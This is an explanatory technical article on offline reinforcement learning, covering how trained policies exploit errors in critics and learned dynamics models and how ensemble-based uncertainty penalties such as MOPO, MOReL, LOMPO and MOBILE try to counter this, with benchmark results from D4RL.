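# Ensemble uncertainty penalties in offline reinforcement learning and their failures

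## Why do policies trained on fixed data exploit their own models and critics?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, on a fixed dataset of past experience, with no further contact with the environment that produced the data. Ordinary ("online") reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which is impractical where trials are expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), gives the example of medicine, where treatment histories already record many decisions and their outcomes, but letting a half-trained policy treat patients would be unacceptable.

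Running a standard algorithm on such records can fail badly. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, tried this with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common online algorithm. They used the hopper-medium dataset, which holds a million steps of a simulated one-legged robot controlled by a mediocre policy. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, SAC scored 0.8, even though it learned from both the recorded actions and the rewards. Plain imitation, which copies the actions and ignores the rewards, scored 54.1.

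### The Bellman update

Researchers describe such tasks as Markov decision processes. At each step the environment is in some state (for the hopper, the positions and speeds of its joints), the policy picks an action, and the environment gives a reward and a next state that depend only on the current state and action. The return is the sum of the rewards, with the reward at t steps after the start multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. The behavior policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that collected the dataset.

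Two kinds of network can help train a policy. A critic, or Q-function, predicts the total discounted reward that follows an action in a state. A dynamics model predicts the next state and the reward. Methods that generate synthetic experience with a learned dynamics model are called model-based, and the rest are called model-free.

A dataset consists of transitions: a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. It does not show what would happen if the policy now in training took over at $s'$, so the critic has to supply that part itself. The Bellman update moves its prediction towards a target:

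$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here π is the current policy and $a'$ is the action it would take next. Bootstrapping means training a value estimate towards a target that contains another value estimate. Actor-critic algorithms such as SAC alternate between this update and a second one, which changes π so that the critic assigns higher values to its actions.

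The reward and next state in the target come from the dataset, but $a'$ comes from the current policy, which may choose an action at $s'$ that the behavior policy never took. The critic, like any neural network, still outputs a value for this out-of-distribution action, but no data has constrained that value. The value then enters the target for $(s,a)$, which is in the dataset, so the critic trains on its own unsupported estimate even where it has data.

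In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error. Its plainest cause is missing data, but they list two others. In a stochastic environment, a finite sample of transitions gives a biased estimate of where an action leads. Training also weights each transition by how often it occurs in the dataset, so the critic may be inaccurate for the actions that the current policy chooses most often, even if the dataset contains some of them.

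Maximizing over a critic's estimates leads to overestimation, a predicted value above the return that the policy actually obtains, even when the critic's errors average zero. Suppose ten actions are each truly worth 10, and the critic's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The policy shifts to whichever action has the highest estimate, and the highest of ten such estimates averages about 13.1, roughly three points too high.

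The next round of updates passes the excess back to the preceding states, where selection may add more. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put the accumulation into an inequality. Write $\zeta_k$ for the critic's total error after $k$ rounds and $\delta_k$ for the new error that round $k$ introduces. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

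This is only an upper bound, but it is large. With γ at 0.99, an error that recurs at every step can accumulate to a hundred times its size. $\delta_k$ is also likely to be large on out-of-distribution actions, because training never directly reduces the error there.

Online algorithms also overestimate some actions, but they correct these errors by collecting new data. When the policy tries an overrated action, the reward is lower than predicted, and training on the new transition lowers the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues remark that overestimation may even be useful online, since it leads the policy to explore actions it has not tried. An offline algorithm collects no new transitions, so the policy keeps moving towards actions that look good only because the critic is wrong about them, which the literature calls exploitation.

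### What the early experiments found

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the diagnosis on the hopper with DDPG, another actor-critic algorithm. In their most telling set-up, two agents trained at the same time on identical data, but only one of them chose the actions. The other did far worse in every trial. The offline agent's value estimates remained unstable even with a large dataset collected with heavy exploration noise to cover many states and actions. When the data came only from an expert, the offline agent soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

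More data does not necessarily stop a policy from exploiting its critic, as it would if the cause were ordinary overfitting. Kumar and colleagues trained SAC on expert data from halfcheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and varied the size of the dataset. Returns were negative while the predicted values grew so large that the plot needs a logarithmic scale, and adding samples did not close the gap. Levine and colleagues point out that in the same experiment the return first improves and then falls sharply as training continues, an "unlearning" that persists in larger datasets.

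Which actions the data covers matters more than how much data there is. On halfcheetah-full-replay, which contains everything a policy experienced on its way to expert level, An and colleagues measured 86.8 for plain SAC, well above imitation at 62.9 and slightly above their own ensemble methods. But SAC can fail even on this kind of dataset. On the full-replay data for another robot, walker2d, it averaged 27.9, with enormous variation between runs, against 68.8 for imitation. Over all 18 locomotion datasets they compared, SAC averaged 16.2 and imitation 49.9. The failure also occurs with discrete actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that on Atari games, with data from a single behavior policy, the existing algorithms did worse than that policy.

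### The same failure in a dynamics model

A policy can also exploit a dynamics model, even though the model learns by supervised learning from recorded next states rather than from its own guesses. The policy trains on rollouts, which are sequences of steps predicted by the model, and the length of a rollout is called its horizon. Because training maximizes predicted return, it pushes the policy towards states and actions where the model's errors raise that return. For instance, a hopper model trained on few examples of falling might predict that a violent lunge leaves the robot upright, and lunging would then have a high predicted return.

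There is one respect in which this route is worse. Levine and colleagues observe that a model-free critic, during training, only ever meets states from the dataset; the actions alone can be unfamiliar. In a rollout the states drift as well, since each imagined state is the input for the next prediction. They give a bound on the damage. Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's real return and $J_\psi(\pi)$ its return in the model, $\epsilon_m$ the model's error on the data, $\epsilon_\pi$ the distance between the policy and the behavior policy, and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward. Then

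$$J(\pi) \ge J_\psi(\pi) - \left[\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

With γ = 0.99, a model error of 0.01, and a policy identical to the behavior policy, the bracket comes to 198 times the largest reward, but no policy can earn more than 100 times that reward in total. Worst-case theory therefore guarantees nothing about long rollouts, even when the model is fairly accurate. A common precaution is to start rollouts from states in the dataset and stop them after a few steps, before the errors compound.

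*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that, for processes with finitely many states and actions, a better model generally cannot remove the problem altogether. It calls a model exploitable if there are two policies of which the first is better in reality and the second is better in the model. Among all policies that may change their behavior over time, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or every policy has the same value. This result establishes only that such a pair exists. Both policies may be poor ones that no training run would ever reach, and the loss may be tiny. The paper therefore also defines a tolerance for small losses and derives a horizon within which a model stays inside that tolerance.

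### Constraints, conservative values and ensembles

The most direct defence is to keep the policy close to the behavior policy, so that out-of-distribution actions seldom enter the targets. Fujimoto and colleagues did this with BCQ, in which a generative network produces actions resembling those in the dataset and the policy takes the one with the highest value under the critic. The definition of "close" matters, because a policy that must match the probabilities of a random behavior policy will be nearly random too, however informative the data. Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed that the policy should only have to avoid actions the behavior policy would hardly ever take, and be free to concentrate on the best of the others.

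Another defence leaves the policy alone and lowers the critic's values for unseen actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced the best-known version, CQL. To the critic's usual training loss it adds

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, μ favors actions that currently have high values, and α sets the strength. Minimizing this pushes down whatever looks attractive and pushes up what the dataset contains. Under mild conditions the estimated value of the policy then stays below its real value. The price is that values can sink too far, and Levine and colleagues suspected in 2020 that excessive pessimism was among the main obstacles to better scores.

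An and colleagues object that both defences hold the policy back from unfamiliar actions, whether those actions are good or bad. Some unseen actions are so close to seen ones that a network predicts their value well, but a policy confined to the data won't take them. A more selective defence would require knowing where the predictions are reliable.

An ensemble is a set of N networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Their disagreement is the spread of their predictions for one input. Training pushes the members towards the same prediction on inputs like those in the dataset, but not on other inputs, where their predictions tend to differ. Strict statistical practice would give each member its own resampled dataset, but Levine and colleagues note that different starting weights are enough in deep learning and that resampling has brought little benefit.

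Disagreement among ensemble members is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and shrinks as data is added. It is supposed to leave out aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and remains no matter how much data is collected. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* with two slot-machine arms. The dataset contains only pulls of one arm, which pays out half the time. Although each payout is random, the ensemble members nearly agree on that arm's average payoff. Their disagreement is about ten times as large for the other arm, which never appears in the dataset.

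Using uncertainty penalties in large problems assumes that ensemble members also disagree more there when the model or critic is wrong. If they do, an algorithm can reduce the policy's incentive to exploit these errors by subtracting an amount that grows with disagreement. Model-based methods subtract it from the imagined rewards, and model-free methods subtract it from the critic's values. But training an ensemble doesn't guarantee that its members will disagree where they are wrong. Networks with the same design and training data can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, which makes the penalty too small to deter the policy.

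By 2020, uncertainty estimates had already worked well for exploration in online learning, where the range of plausible values only has to include some good behavior, however much bad behavior it also includes. In offline learning, the estimate has to measure how far the critic can be trusted, which Levine and colleagues called "a much higher bar" that year. An estimate that is too wide stops the policy from improving, and one that is too narrow lets the policy exploit the critic's errors. They judged that policy constraints and conservative values were ahead of methods relying on uncertainty alone.

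### The benchmarks and their scores

Since then researchers have compared these methods mostly on D4RL, a suite of simulated tasks with ready-made datasets that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, released. Its most popular part is locomotion, with the robots hopper, halfcheetah and walker2d. A dataset's name joins the robot to the source of the data:

| Name | Source of the data |
|---|---|
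| random | an untrained policy |
| medium | a partly trained policy, at about a third of expert performance |
| medium-replay (also "mixed") | everything a policy experienced in training up to medium level |
| medium-expert | medium and expert data in equal parts |
| expert | a fully trained policy |
| full-replay | everything a policy experienced in training up to expert level |

Most of these datasets contain a million steps. Medium-replay had about 100,000 to 200,000 in the original release, and medium-expert has two million.

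In the Adroit tasks, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom twirls a pen, hammers a nail, opens a door or moves a ball. The data is scarce and narrow. The "human" datasets contain 25 demonstrations per task, and the "cloned" datasets mix demonstrations with the output of a policy that imitates them. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze and receives a reward only on arrival. In the larger mazes, the policy must join pieces of different recorded trajectories, because the recorded robot was usually heading for a different goal.

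Returns differ hugely in scale from task to task, so D4RL converts them to a normalized score:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a random return of −280.18 and an expert return of 12,135 for halfcheetah, so a score of 50 means a return of about 5,930. All datasets for the same robot use the same two reference returns. Some policies outperform the expert and score above 100. In AntMaze, the score is the percentage of attempts that reach the goal.

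Fu and colleagues acknowledged that D4RL leaves out environments with real randomness, such as markets or patients. *NeoRL* (2021) was designed to be closer to practice, with random dynamics and smaller datasets collected by cautious behavior policies. Its successor, NeoRL2 (2025), has tasks modelled on industrial control, nuclear fusion and health care. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) reports that these tasks have long delays and outside disturbances.

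D4RL is still the default benchmark, according to Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) in *Minari*, although it depends on simulator software that is no longer maintained. They have regenerated its datasets on current software, but the new data is not identical to the old. They also offer a separate locomotion collection with stronger experts, whose returns are 1.34 times D4RL's reference on halfcheetah and 1.49 times on walker2d. A score of 100 on that collection therefore represents a better policy than a score of 100 on D4RL, so the two scores should not be reported in the same table.

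## How does disagreement among dynamics models become a penalty, and what does it guarantee?

In May 2020 two groups independently published methods that train a policy inside a learned dynamics model and make regions where the model is uncertain less rewarding. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) ends a rollout with a heavy penalty once the ensemble members differ too much. Each method creates a pessimistic decision process, a version of the learned environment in which a policy should never score higher than it would in reality. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximize the pessimistic return. As long as that return is a lower bound on the real one, a policy can't score well just by exploiting the model's errors, because it must do at least as well in reality.

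### MOPO step by step

MOPO modifies MBPO, a model-based algorithm for online learning. MOPO first trains seven networks on the dataset. Each takes a state and an action and predicts the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution over the next state and the reward. MOPO then keeps the five networks with the smallest errors on 1,000 held-out transitions.

Rollouts come next. The algorithm draws a state from the dataset, lets the current policy choose an action, picks one of the five networks at random, and samples a next state and a reward $r$ from that network's prediction. It repeats this for $h$ steps, where $h$ was 1 or 5 in the D4RL experiments. Before storing an imagined transition, it replaces the reward with

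$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error and λ sets the weight of the penalty. SAC then trains the critic and the policy on batches in which 5% of the transitions are recorded and the rest are imagined. The recorded ones carry no penalty. The updated policy generates new rollouts and the cycle repeats, while the dynamics models stay fixed.

### The lower bound on real return

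As before, let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's real return and $J_\psi(\pi)$ its unpenalized return in the learned model. Write $V(s)$ for the real return of $\pi$ from state $s$ onwards, $T(s,a)$ for the real distribution of next states, and $\hat T(s,a)$ for the model's.

To compare the two returns, suppose the policy runs in the model for the first $j$ steps and in reality from then on. With $j = 0$ its return is $J(\pi)$, and as $j$ grows the return approaches $J_\psi(\pi)$. Raising $j$ by one changes the source of a single next state, which now comes from the model instead of from reality. Everything after that state still happens in reality, so the change is worth a difference in $V$:

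$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T(s,a)}\big[V(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,a)}\big[V(s')\big].$$

Adding up all the changes gives

$$J_\psi(\pi) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1} G(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the states and actions come from a rollout in the model. This equation is exact, but nobody can compute its right-hand side from a dataset, because $V$ depends on the real environment.

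Yu and colleagues therefore replace $G$ with a larger quantity that depends only on the model's error. The total variation distance $D$ between two distributions is the largest gap between their averages of any function that stays between −1 and 1. If no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size, then $V$ is never larger than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and so

$$|G(s,a)| \le \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, D\big(\hat T(s,a), T(s,a)\big).$$

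Now suppose that $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as this distance for every state and action. Yu and colleagues call such an estimator admissible. Setting $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ then makes the penalty at each step at least as large as the return that the model's error at that step could have added, and the lower bound follows:

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

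For a given policy, the proof requires $u$ to be large enough only at the states and actions the policy reaches in the model. But training could lead the policy to any state or action, and tends to lead it to those where the penalty is too small, so in practice $u$ has to be large enough wherever the policy could go during training.

### What pessimism can cost

A lower bound alone would be easy to get: an enormous penalty everywhere would also provide one, and would teach the policy nothing. The more informative result concerns how much return the method gives up. Let $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ be the discounted sum of $u$ along a rollout of π in the model, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest penalized return. Then

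$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \sup_{\pi}\big\{J(\pi) - 2\lambda\, \epsilon_u(\pi)\big\}.$$

The factor of 2 arises because, for any good policy π, the model may underestimate the real return by up to $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, and the penalty then subtracts up to another $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$. The penalized return of $\hat\pi$ is at least as high as that of π, and the real return of $\hat\pi$ is no lower than its penalized return. The real return of $\hat\pi$ is therefore at most $2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$ below that of π.

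π can be the behavior policy. The model should be accurate along that policy's trajectories, so $\hat\pi$ should do about as well as the behavior policy or better. π can also be the optimal policy, and then the loss in return depends on the uncertainty along the optimal policy's trajectories in the model. With a perfect model and $u = 0$, the loss is zero, although practical implementations fail in that case.

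With γ = 0.99 and an average $u$ of 0.01 along a good policy's path, $\epsilon_u$ is 1, λ is 99 times the largest reward, and the permitted loss is 198 times the largest reward, the same as in the unpenalized bound from Levine and colleagues. But with an admissible penalty, the model has to be accurate along the path of one good policy, rather than along the path of the learned policy, which training pushes towards the model's errors.

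D4RL's simulators have no randomness in their dynamics, so the real next state is a single point, and a model that predicts a normal distribution gives that point zero probability. The total variation distance between the two is therefore at its maximum value of 2 at every state and action, however close the prediction is, and an admissible penalty cannot distinguish good predictions from bad ones.

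Yu and colleagues also give a version that avoids this difficulty. If $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, then $|G|$ is at most $L$ times the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. When the environment and the model are both deterministic, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the predicted and the real next state. Yu and colleagues still prefer total variation, because there is generally no way to verify the smoothness assumption. For a hopper about to fall, a tiny difference in posture can decide most of the remaining return, so $L$ might have to be very large.

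### What MOPO subtracts in practice

No known statistic of an ensemble satisfies the admissibility condition, and finding one is difficult because two environments can behave identically on every recorded transition but differently elsewhere. They yield the same dataset, and therefore the same ensemble and the same $u$, but the model's error outside the data differs between them. Without assumptions about how the environment behaves beyond the data, only a maximal penalty on every unrecorded action is safe in both. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator they use has no guarantee and defend it by its results.

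That estimator is

$$u(s,a) = \max_{i=1,\dots,N} \big\|\Sigma_i(s,a)\big\|_F,$$

the largest standard deviation predicted by any member, with the norm combining the coordinates of the state into one number. It does not measure disagreement between the members' means. Five members could predict five quite different next states, each with a small standard deviation, and the penalty would stay small.

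A predicted standard deviation primarily estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the environment. Yu and colleagues wanted to capture epistemic uncertainty as well, and expected that taking the maximum over an ensemble would add some caution about missing data. In a random environment, the resulting penalty can be large even where the model is accurate. In the slot-machine example of Ni and colleagues, if a win pays 1, the recorded arm's payoff has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With λ = 1, MOPO's penalty would cancel the entire average payoff, even if the ensemble had learned the odds perfectly.

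Once $u$ is a heuristic, the theoretical value of λ no longer applies. Yu and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune, which should be larger if $u$ underestimates the real error and smaller if it overestimates it. Their D4RL results use values between 0.5 and 5. The theory also assumes a known reward function, as *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes of both MOPO and MOReL, but MOPO's networks predict the reward. This gap is easier to close. The same argument holds if the reward is treated as one more coordinate of the next state, but $u$ must then cover errors in the reward as well.

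### How much the penalty helped

On the twelve D4RL datasets that Yu and colleagues used, MOPO averaged 36.7 and MBPO, which has no penalty, averaged 23.5. MOPO scored higher on every dataset except hopper-medium-expert, where it scored 23.7, MBPO scored 56.0, and plain imitation scored 111.9.

A more direct test varied only the penalty. It included two tasks in which the policy has to go beyond the behavior in the data. For halfcheetah-jump, Yu and colleagues took the recorded experience of a robot learning to run and recomputed the rewards to favor jumping. For ant-angle, they took data from a four-legged robot that had learned to run straight ahead, then recomputed the rewards to favor running at a 30-degree angle. The ensemble penalty is the largest distance between any member's mean prediction and the ensemble's average. The true-error penalty is the distance between the predicted and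 real next states, which requires access to the simulator. The table gives unnormalized average returns with standard deviations over runs.

| Penalty | halfcheetah-medium-replay | walker2d-medium-replay | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| Largest predicted deviation (default) | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
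| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| True error | 6,984 ± 148 | not available | 3,819 ± 136 | not available |

Yu and colleagues conclude that both practical penalties do significantly better than none. The ant-angle results clearly support this. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, the penalty made runs more consistent but did not change the average, and on walker2d the gain is about as large as the variation between runs. The halfcheetah-jump result without a penalty is hard to interpret because MBPO, which is nominally almost the same algorithm, reached 2,971 on that task.

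Replacing the estimated uncertainty with the model's true error raised the normalized score by about 4.6 points on halfcheetah-medium-replay and did not raise it on halfcheetah-jump. Yu and colleagues take the small gap as evidence that their uncertainty estimate is good. It could equally mean that on these tasks the accuracy of the penalty matters little, so long as there is some penalty. Two tasks are too few to tell which explanation is right.

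The two altered tasks do show that a penalized policy can outperform the data it was trained on. The best recorded trajectory earned 1,809 under the jumping reward, and MOPO more than doubled that. But when Yu and colleagues raised the ant's target angle to 60 degrees, MOPO's average return fell to 841, less than half the best recorded trajectory's return, and at 90 degrees it was negative.

### MOReL's absorbing state

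MOReL labels every state-action pair as known or unknown. In theory, a pair is known if the model's total variation error there is guaranteed to be at most some small α. Known pairs keep their ordinary reward and the model's prediction of the next state. An unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that if κ equals the largest reward, no policy's return in this process can exceed its real return by more than a term proportional to α and another for errors in the distribution of starting states. Leaving aside that second error and any failure to find the best policy in the pessimistic process, the loss relative to the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is at most

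$$\frac{4\gamma r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha \;+\; \frac{2 r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau}\big],$$

where τ is the number of steps that $\pi^*$ takes in the real environment before it first meets an unknown pair. As the dataset grows, α shrinks towards zero and only the last term remains. With γ = 0.99, it comes to about 73 times the largest reward if $\pi^*$ leaves the known region after 100 steps, and to 1.3 times if it leaves after 500.

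Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Kidambi and colleagues construct an environment in which the reward lies at the end of a chain of states, and only one of the three actions in each state leads to the next. If the dataset omits most of the chain, any offline algorithm can do no better than choose actions at random in the missing states, and the expected time to reach the end grows exponentially with the chain's length. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on MOReL's bound by more than a logarithmic factor.

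MOReL ends a rollout at the first unknown action, so its penalty depends on when the policy takes one. MOPO's penalty instead accumulates with every uncertain step. Yu and colleagues see this as an advantage for MOPO, since its policy may take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

The practical version of MOReL replaces the guarantee with actual disagreement between means. It trains four networks and computes the largest distance between any two of their predictions,

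$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j} \big\|\mu_i(s,a) - \mu_j(s,a)\big\|_2.$$

A state-action pair is unknown if this disagreement exceeds a threshold, which the user has to tune. The theorem does not cover this rule, because four networks that agree may all be wrong. Kidambi and colleagues did check the theorem's main prediction by experiment. On data from partly trained policies, they plotted the pessimistic and real returns during training, and the pessimistic return never rose substantially above the real one.

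They also trained policies in the learned model without a safeguard. These policies often did as well as the best model-free methods of the time, but on hopper, halfcheetah and walker2d their real returns could drop quickly after a few hundred steps of policy improvement, as one would expect if the policies were exploiting errors in the model. With the HALT state, returns rose almost steadily.

On the same twelve D4RL datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4, against 54.9 for CQL and 36.6 for MOPO. MOReL's lead over MOPO came from hopper and walker2d; MOPO scored higher on all four halfcheetah datasets. These averages are weak evidence about which measure of uncertainty is better, because MOReL and MOPO also use different policy optimizers and ensemble sizes.

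### One prediction under several penalties

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the measure of uncertainty from the rest of the algorithm. They treated each measure, including MOReL's pairwise gap, as something to subtract from the reward. To those already in use they added the ensemble standard deviation, which is common in statistics but which they found surprisingly rare in this field:

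$$\sigma_{\text{ens}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2\big) - \bar\mu^2}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation that member $i$ predicts, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The expression is the standard deviation of the distribution formed by pooling all the members' predictions, so it grows with both the noise the members predict and the differences between their means.

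A small example shows how much the measures differ. Suppose the state has one coordinate, and five members predict means of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 for its next value, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The imagined reward is 2 and λ is 5. The last two columns repeat the calculation for members that all predict a mean of 1.0.

| Measure of uncertainty | Value, means differ | Penalized reward | Value, means agree | Penalized reward |
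|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted deviation (MOPO) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Largest distance from the average mean | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Largest pairwise gap (from MOReL) | 0.60 | −1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

With the same λ, the same action looks worthwhile under MOPO's measure and harmful under the pairwise gap, so a weight tuned for one penalty does not carry over to the other. Rescaling the weight isn't enough. A λ of 1.67 would give the pairwise gap the same effect as MOPO's penalty when the means differ, but when the means agree the gap is zero, while MOPO still subtracts a full point. MOReL's original rule uses a threshold. At 0.5 the action would lead to HALT, and at 0.7 it would incur no penalty.

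### LOMPO: penalties for policies that see images

For a robot that sees through a camera, an ensemble of models that each predict whole images would take a lot of computation. Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models*, avoid this with LOMPO. An encoder compresses each image into a short vector, the latent state, and the ensemble predicts only the next latent state. All the members share the encoder, so their predictions can be compared.

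In a rollout, each of the $K$ members samples a next latent state, and LOMPO picks one of these samples, $s'$, at random. It then computes how probable $s'$ is under every member and uses the variance of the logarithms as its penalty:

$$u = \mathrm{Var}\big(\{\log \hat T_i(s' \mid s,a),\; i = 1,\dots,K\}\big).$$

Rafailov and colleagues chose this measure because it responds to differences in the members' standard deviations as well as in their means. The measure also depends heavily on which value is sampled. With the five predictions above, the variance is 0.26 for a sampled value of 1.0 and 2.51 for a value of 1.3. With λ = 5, the penalized rewards are 0.69 and −10.6, respectively. Lu and colleagues later found that this penalty correlates only weakly with real errors on tasks without images.

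MOPO's theory carries over if the latent states form a Markov decision process and $u$ is admissible. Rafailov and colleagues assume the first condition and state that they have no admissible estimator.

Their experiments nevertheless contain some of the strongest early evidence for penalizing. On eleven simulated datasets, they compared LOMPO with a similar latent-space method that has no penalty. LOMPO scored higher on nine, tied on one and scored slightly lower on one. On medium-replay data for the Adroit pen task, LOMPO scored 82.8 and the other method scored 5.2. They also trained a real robot arm to close a drawer, using 1,000 recorded trajectories from an earlier project. LOMPO fully closed the drawer in 19 of 25 attempts, and the method without a penalty never did.

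The penalty did not help where the data was too narrow. On expert demonstrations of opening a door, both methods scored 0, while imitation learning scored 97.4.

### MOBILE: disagreement about value

The formulas so far measure uncertainty about the next state, but that uncertainty matters only if it affects the policy's return. Five models may disagree about the angle of a robot's foot when every predicted angle leads to an equally good stride. They may also differ only slightly about a posture that determines whether the robot falls. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* describes a related mismatch between the theory, which bounds the effect of model error on final performance, and practical algorithms, which penalize the error at each step through the reward.

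In *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measure uncertainty in units of value instead. They argue that penalties like MOPO's only loosely bound the error in the Bellman target, which is the quantity that should matter. Their method, MOBILE, computes a Bellman target with each dynamics model in the ensemble. The more these targets differ, the more it lowers the target used for training.

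Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a penalty of the same kind. Let $\bar q_i$ be the critic's average value over next states sampled from model $i$. Apart from a rule for cutting rollouts short, their update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bar q_i \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{std}\big(\bar q_1,\dots,\bar q_M\big),$$

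where $M$ is the number of models. In the example with five predictions, suppose the critic's value is ten times the state's coordinate. Taking the critic's value at each mean gives 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13, with a standard deviation of 2. If the critic gives the same value to all five states, the penalty is zero, although the models disagree exactly as much as before.

This brings the penalty close to the quantity $G$ in MOPO's derivation, which is the difference in real value between the next state the model predicts and the real next state. MOBILE uses the critic instead of the unknown $V$ and the other ensemble members instead of the real dynamics. Either substitute can be wrong, because the members may share an error and the critic may be wrong about unfamiliar states, for instance by assigning a fallen robot almost the same value as an upright one. Sun and colleagues report that their measure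 was significantly closer to the true Bellman error than the measures they compared it with, and that MOBILE outperformed earlier methods on most tasks in D4RL and NeoRL.

Later methods combine these ideas or move them to another part of the algorithm. Fang and colleagues add a cut-off like MOReL's. They end a rollout when even the most plausible next state their model can find scores too low. *VIPO* uses inconsistency between value estimates to train the dynamics model itself, on the grounds that heuristic uncertainty estimates can be unreliable.

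## Does disagreement among dynamics models track their real errors?

MOPO's guarantee requires a penalty large enough to cover the model's errors, but researchers can't check this from a dataset alone. On a benchmark, they can partly check it by putting the simulated robot into any state, applying an action and comparing the real next state with the predicted one. Lu and colleagues compared six penalties this way on halfcheetah and hopper, then examined how much different settings could improve MOPO's performance.

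### Two tests against the simulator

In the first test, Lu and colleagues trained seven models on one dataset, such as hopper-medium, and had them predict transitions from other datasets for the same robot. These transitions come from other policies, so many are unlike the training data, but none of those policies had learned to exploit the models' errors.

The second test is closer to offline training. It used policies trained inside the model without any penalty, keeping the five whose returns the model overestimated most. These policies generated rollouts in the model, and the simulator then computed the true next state for each imagined state and action.

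For both tests, the table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared prediction error. A value of 1 means the penalty ranks transitions exactly as their errors do, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. Rank correlation does not depend on the scale of a penalty, which λ changes anyway. The last penalty comes from an online method and measures how far one member's predicted distribution is from the pooled prediction of the others.

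| Penalty | Halfcheetah, other datasets | Halfcheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise gap (from MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
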